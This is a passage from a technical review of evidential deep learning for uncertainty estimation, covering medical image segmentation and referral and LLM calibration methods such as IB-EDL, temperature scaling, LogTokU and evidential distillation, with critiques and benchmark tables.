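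Segmentation labels don't teach the network what a sensible uncertainty map looks like. *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation* (2025) tries to teach this by supervising the uncertainty, u, directly, in a way inspired by human reasoning. If this works, u may better match where people expect doubt, but the match would reflect the rules the researchers chose as well as the evidence in the scans.

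Liver fibrosis is the scarring that accompanies many liver diseases, and staging it means judging how severe the damage is. *A Reliable and Interpretable Framework of Multi-view Learning for Liver Fibrosis Staging* (2023) treats small patches of a scan and the whole liver as separate views and fuses their opinions. An extended version, *MERIT* (2024), uses a fusion rule that depends on the type of feature. A doctor can then see which view led to the result. But the whole-liver view contains the same tissue as the patches, so adding their evidence would count some of it twice, as with the pseudo-view in trusted fusion.

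The stages of fibrosis also have an order, which a single u doesn't capture. A network that splits its belief between two neighbouring stages can have the same u as one that splits it between the mildest and the most severe. The second case is far more serious for treatment, so a referral rule would also need to take into account how the belief is spread over the stages.

### When doctors see the uncertainty

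Neither the chest X-ray study nor the retinal study tested whether doctors make better decisions when they see the uncertainty u. The radiologists in the first study only supplied labels, and the second assumes that an ophthalmologist would correct every referred case. Neither study reports a system in routine use. Ghesu and colleagues state that their results are not commercially available. Wang and colleagues consider their model ready for clinical implementation, but they tested it only on stored images.

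Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, asked experienced radiation oncologists to correct a network's outlines for prostate cancer treatment. When the oncologists could see a map of the network's uncertainty, they were less likely to edit regions of low uncertainty, and the map could also save them time. This is helpful if the outline is right in those regions, but if the network is confidently wrong, the map could discourage a correction that the patient needs. Tests of referral therefore have to count the errors that remain among cases with a low u, as well as the improvement from removing cases with a high u.

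Other uncertainty methods also show a gap between tests on stored images and clinical use. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), which uses dropout to select brain scans for review, used data from only one source and did not test the method with doctors. Its dataset also lacked patient identifiers, so slices from one patient could appear in both the training and the test data. Such overlap would make the network look more certain and more accurate than it would be with new patients.

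*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) evaluates dropout and ensembles for diagnosing glioma, a type of brain tumour, but leaves open whether retraining the network changes the ranking of cases. If two training runs of a referral system have the same average accuracy but refer different patients, whether a particular patient sees a specialist depends partly on chance.

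## Uncertainty of large language models

A large language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification, so the model could output an opinion about the next token. But the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the choice of prior weight W has a large effect. With 32,000 tokens, a model needs about 288,000 units of evidence to give one token a probability of 0.9 if W = 32,000, but only 18 if W = 2.

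The classes also aren't mutually exclusive, as digits are, because many wordings can express the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, with "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The entropy over wordings is 1.09, but the entropy over meanings, called *semantic entropy*, is only 0.61. Estimating it requires several sampled answers and a way to group them by meaning, so it takes much more computation than a token probability. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues object in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that such estimates ignore meanings absent from the sample. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

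Developers train large language models with softmax, and few researchers can afford to retrain them from scratch. Evidential methods therefore fine-tune a trained model, calculate evidence from its raw scores, or train it to imitate a slower method.

### Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the vocabulary problem because the only classes are the option letters. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), Li, Rügamer and colleagues converted the model's scores for these letters to evidence with softplus and fine-tuned the model on six sets of questions.

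Ordinary fine-tuning made the models badly overconfident. On ARC-C, a set of difficult school science questions, Llama 3 8B answered 79.7% correctly with an expected calibration error of 19.7%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99%. The original evidential loss reduced the calibration error to 6.5% on ARC-C but nearly doubled it on another dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining overconfidence to the loss, which keeps rewarding evidence for the correct option.

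IB-EDL uses an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information about the question can pass into the evidence. The model draws several random versions of its scores, converts each to evidence and averages the results. A small extra output layer sets the amount of randomness. The loss also includes a penalty that grows with the square of the scores, including the correct option's. With four options, doubling the correct option's evidence from 20 to 40 lowers the expected squared error by only 0.02 but roughly quadruples this penalty.

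The table gives calibration errors, in percent, for Llama 3 8B. Laplace-LoRA is a Bayesian method built on LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.7 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Ensemble | 18.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 16.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
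| Laplace-LoRA | 18.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Original evidential method | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| R-EDL | 10.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| IB-EDL | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

IB-EDL had the lowest error on four of the six sets, with about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning and less than 2% more computation. Evidential training also worked better with wrong labels. When Li and colleagues randomly changed 30% of the training labels for ARC-E, ordinary fine-tuning was 80.3% accurate, the original evidential method 87.6% and IB-EDL 88.1%.

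The table omits *temperature scaling*, the competing method that needs the least compute. It divides every score by one number chosen on held-out questions. With two options, dividing by three shrinks a lead of 6 to 2 and lowers the leading option's probability from 0.998 to 0.88. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison for Qwen2-7B. Two of the researchers behind IB-EDL worked on the paper, so the test is unlikely to be biased against that method. The paper's own method, Duo, adds a smaller model's scores to those of the main model, with one weight for each model.

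| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.1 | 4.7 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| IB-EDL | 4.9 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Duo | 3.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than IB-EDL on five of the six datasets, though the difference on ARC-C is within the variation between runs. Temperature scaling needs some held-out labels but no special loss function. Anyone who only wants calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions therefore has little reason to train an evidential model.

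### One option too many

Temperature scaling provides no uncertainty mass u, so an evidential model might still be better at recognising unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA and used u to distinguish OpenBookQA questions from those in other datasets. They reported AUROCs of 0.93 for ARC-C, 0.95 for ARC-E and 0.85 for CommonsenseQA.

McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that these figures came largely from a mismatch in the number of classes. The released code used four classes for OpenBookQA but five for the two ARC sets, although over 99% of ARC questions have four options. CommonsenseQA does have five. With 16 units of evidence, u is 4/20 = 0.20 for four classes and 5/21 = 0.24 for five, even if no evidence supports the fifth. The extra class therefore made the unfamiliar questions look more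 uncertain.

McNamara reran the code with four classes throughout, leaving out the CommonsenseQA questions whose correct answer was the fifth option:

| Unfamiliar questions | IB-EDL, mismatched | IB-EDL, corrected | Original evidential method, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ARC-E | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

These low values are weak evidence against u, because OpenBookQA and ARC both contain science questions, and a model that can answer one set may rightly assign low uncertainty to the other. Mathematics questions are a fairer test. When the familiar and unfamiliar questions both had four classes, IB-EDL had an AUROC of 0.87 and the original method 0.92. In McNamara's independent implementation, the values were 0.72 and 0.90, respectively. The bottleneck improved calibration, but it didn't make u better at detecting the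 most unfamiliar questions.

The mistake also has a history. McNamara traced the five-class setting to the Laplace-LoRA code, from which later projects had copied it.

Multiple choice also makes evidence harder to interpret as a count. In a digit classifier, evidence for "3" can at least represent similar images of a 3. The letter B means something different in every question, so evidence for B can't represent earlier questions whose answer was B.

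### Evidence from raw scores

In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) present LogTokU, a method that needs no fine-tuning. It treats the model's raw scores, or *logits*, as evidence that the model accumulated during training. They argue that softmax discards the difference between a question that appeared three times in training, with three different answers, and one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers.

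For each generated token, the method takes the K highest scores as Dirichlet parameters α₁, …, α_K, with sum α₀, and computes two uncertainties:

AU = −Σ (αₖ/α₀) · [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) has the same form as u. The two formulas don't quite match, because AU uses the scores directly as the Dirichlet parameters, while EU treats them as evidence and adds 1 to each.

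Together they separate four cases:

| AU | EU | Interpretation | Example from a medical conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model doesn't know | Recommending chromium for diabetes |
| Low | High | Little knowledge, but one clear suggestion | Repeating a drug name from earlier in the text |
| Low | Low | The model knows the one right token | "been" after "has" |
| High | Low | The model knows several right tokens | A comma that many other words could replace |

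A token probability can be misleading in the second and fourth cases. When Ma and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, its top choice had a probability of only 0.377, although many names would have been right.

They define a token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU), so only a token with both uncertainties high counts as clearly unreliable. The reliability of an answer is the average over its least reliable tokens. They tested whether this score separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An automatic comparison with reference answers determined which answers were right. The table gives AUROCs:

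| Model | Token probability | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

LogTokU did best with every model and needed no samples beyond the answer itself. But TruthfulQA puts semantic entropy at an unusual disadvantage, because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every sample, and semantic entropy then measures no uncertainty. The results may be quite different on ordinary factual questions.

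A second experiment tested EU alone. The model named one emotion in a tweet and added a second if EU was low, gaining a point if the second was right and losing one if it was wrong. With Llama 2 13B, the normalised score was 86%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. However, the rule based on probability added a second emotion when the *first* had a high probability, which is strange because that leaves little probability for any other emotion. Ma and colleagues didn't test the obvious alternative, the probability of the second emotion itself.

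### Adding a constant to every score

There is a more basic objection to reading evidence from raw scores. As with prior networks, adding the same constant to every score changes the total evidence but none of the model's predictions. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 1:

| Scores | Softmax probabilities | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
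| 14, 12, 11 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 1.07 | 0.075 | 12.5 |
| 104, 102, 101 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 1.10 | 0.010 | 94 |

All three models would assign the same probabilities to text and have the same training loss. Yet the first has the highest EU, while the last has a low EU, which suggests extensive knowledge. AU also changes, approaching its maximum of ln 3 = 1.10, as if the three tokens were equally likely. The loss thus doesn't determine the total, much as it didn't determine the width of the Dirichlet distribution in the theorem by Jürgens and colleagues.

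The constant can differ between texts. A language model computes each token's score as the dot product of a vector for that token and a vector h that represents the text so far. Adding a vector c to every token's vector raises all the scores by c·h, which may be 10 for one text and 0 for another. The altered model behaves identically on every text, but it can rank the texts differently by EU.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they argue that training restrains the scores anyway. They rewrite the cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms meant to constrain the scores. The algebra is right, but when a constant is added, the changes in the two parts cancel exactly, so the extra terms don't restrain the scores. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.170 for both of the first two rows. The evidential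 part is 0.693 for the first row and 0.981 for the second, and the remaining terms are −0.523 and −0.811.

### What else could fix the total

Training could still give the total some meaning. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a token's score is pₖ − 1 for the correct token and pₖ for every other token. For the three tokens, the gradients are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042, which add up to zero. If training adjusted the scores directly, it would therefore raise some and lower others without changing their sum. In a large vocabulary, the top few scores would then measure how far the leading tokens have risen above the average. Penalties on large weights could have a similar effect, because they discourage a component that all the token vectors share.

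But that height above the average is

zₖ − average of z = ln pₖ − average of ln p

so anyone can compute it from the softmax probabilities of the full vocabulary. Softmax hasn't destroyed the information; the highest probability just doesn't show it. A direct test would subtract the average score before applying the formula. If the AUROC stayed the same, the useful signal would come from the probabilities. If it fell, something in the training or architecture must have given the constant a meaning. Ma and colleagues didn't run this test. They compared LogTokU with token probability, token entropy and several sampling-based methods, and its lead over these fits either explanation.

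Another option is to teach the model what the total should mean. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tried this with a very small model that predicts the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. At this scale, one can count exactly how often each context occurred in training. The model outputs its probabilities and Dirichlet strength S separately, so changing S can't change a prediction.

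With the usual evidential loss, S had a correlation of 0.001 with the counts after Wang controlled for the model's confidence. He then trained S on the counts of 80% of the contexts, and on the other 20% the correlation was 0.20. When a common context and a rare one had nearly the same prediction, S was higher for the common one 82% of the time. The resulting u could also be used to detect contexts absent from the training text, with an AUROC of 0.77, whereas the entropy of an ordinary model did no better than chance.

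This supports the idea that a network can learn to estimate how much data supports a prediction, but only if it is given that amount as a training target. The estimate didn't help the model decide when to abstain. When Wang rejected the predictions with the highest u first, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage was 51.5%, about what random rejection would give. Rejecting by entropy gave 28.3%. More than half of the errors occurred in contexts the model had seen, where the next character was often hard to predict. Exact counts are also a poor target for a large model, since a question with entirely familiar content can be worded in a new way.

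*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) adapts the scores of already trained models for use as Dirichlet parameters. The paper offers a purely practical justification, acknowledging that the method's benefits are largely empirical and that multiplying the scores by a single number is often enough.

### Distilling a slower teacher

Distillation provides a training target for the evidence without requiring counts. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) applied ensemble distribution distillation to Mistral 7B. One teacher was the model prompted in roughly 10 to 20 different ways to classify a text. The other used Laplace-LoRA to sample 10,000 sets of weights. One student learned a Dirichlet distribution from the teacher's separate predictions, and another, with a softmax output, learned only their average.

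The Dirichlet student classified the Amazon reviews in 252 seconds, compared with 4,336 for the teacher with many prompts. Across four datasets it was 11 to 36 times as fast. The softmax student was just as fast, so the saving comes from distillation and not from the Dirichlet output. The table gives calibration errors in percent:

| Dataset | Prompt teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student | Laplace teacher | Dirichlet student | Softmax student |
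|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| YouTube comments | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Yahoo questions | 19.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The Dirichlet student was better calibrated on three of the four datasets with the prompt teacher, but on only one with the Laplace teacher. Fixing its total evidence so that u is 0.2 for every text lowered the calibration error from 1.9% to 0.3% on SST2, and lowered it slightly on YouTube. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the student has learned which texts it should be more uncertain about.

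Detecting unfamiliar texts is a better test of that. For students trained on Amazon reviews, mutual information separated film reviews from Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the prompt teacher. Nemani and colleagues recognise that a student can't learn to do this from its teacher, and suggest that early stopping or the Dirichlet form may be responsible. Whatever the cause, the student's uncertainty doesn't accurately reproduce the teacher's disagreement.

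As with the extra option in IB-EDL, the number of classes alone can explain the perfect AUROC of 1.00 that total entropy gave on Yahoo questions. Yahoo has ten classes and Amazon has two. The student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16, but entropy over two classes can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The choice of teacher also determines what the uncertainty means. Disagreement between a model's predictions under different prompts shows how sensitive the model is to wording, which more training data may not reduce. Laplace-LoRA samples weights that are plausible given the training data, so disagreement between the resulting predictions is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

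### Long answers and current models

Li, Ma, Nemani and their colleagues did not test their methods on long answers or current frontier models. The fine-tuned models chose an option, the distilled ones chose a label, and LogTokU was applied to the mostly short answers to TruthfulQA. The largest model was Llama 3 70B, from 2024.

LogTokU is the only one of these methods that applies directly to free text, but its score for an answer depends on length. If 2% of tokens look unreliable, an answer of 50 tokens contains one on average and an answer of 500 contains ten. An average over the ten least reliable tokens would therefore be lower for the long answer, even if both were equally accurate, and it wouldn't show which claim to check. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) uses LogTokU as a baseline but scores each token as −AU × EU instead of the reciprocal of AU × EU, which can reverse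 the ranking of two answers. If the products are 1 and 3.5 in one answer and 2 and 2 in another, the first answer is more reliable under the original formula and less reliable under the other.

Users who see only a commercial model's text or probabilities can't recover the constant in its raw scores. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes training an open proxy model to reproduce the closed model's answers and calculating evidence from the proxy's top scores. But two proxies could reproduce the answers equally well and still differ in the constant, so a proxy's total evidence may not match the closed model's.
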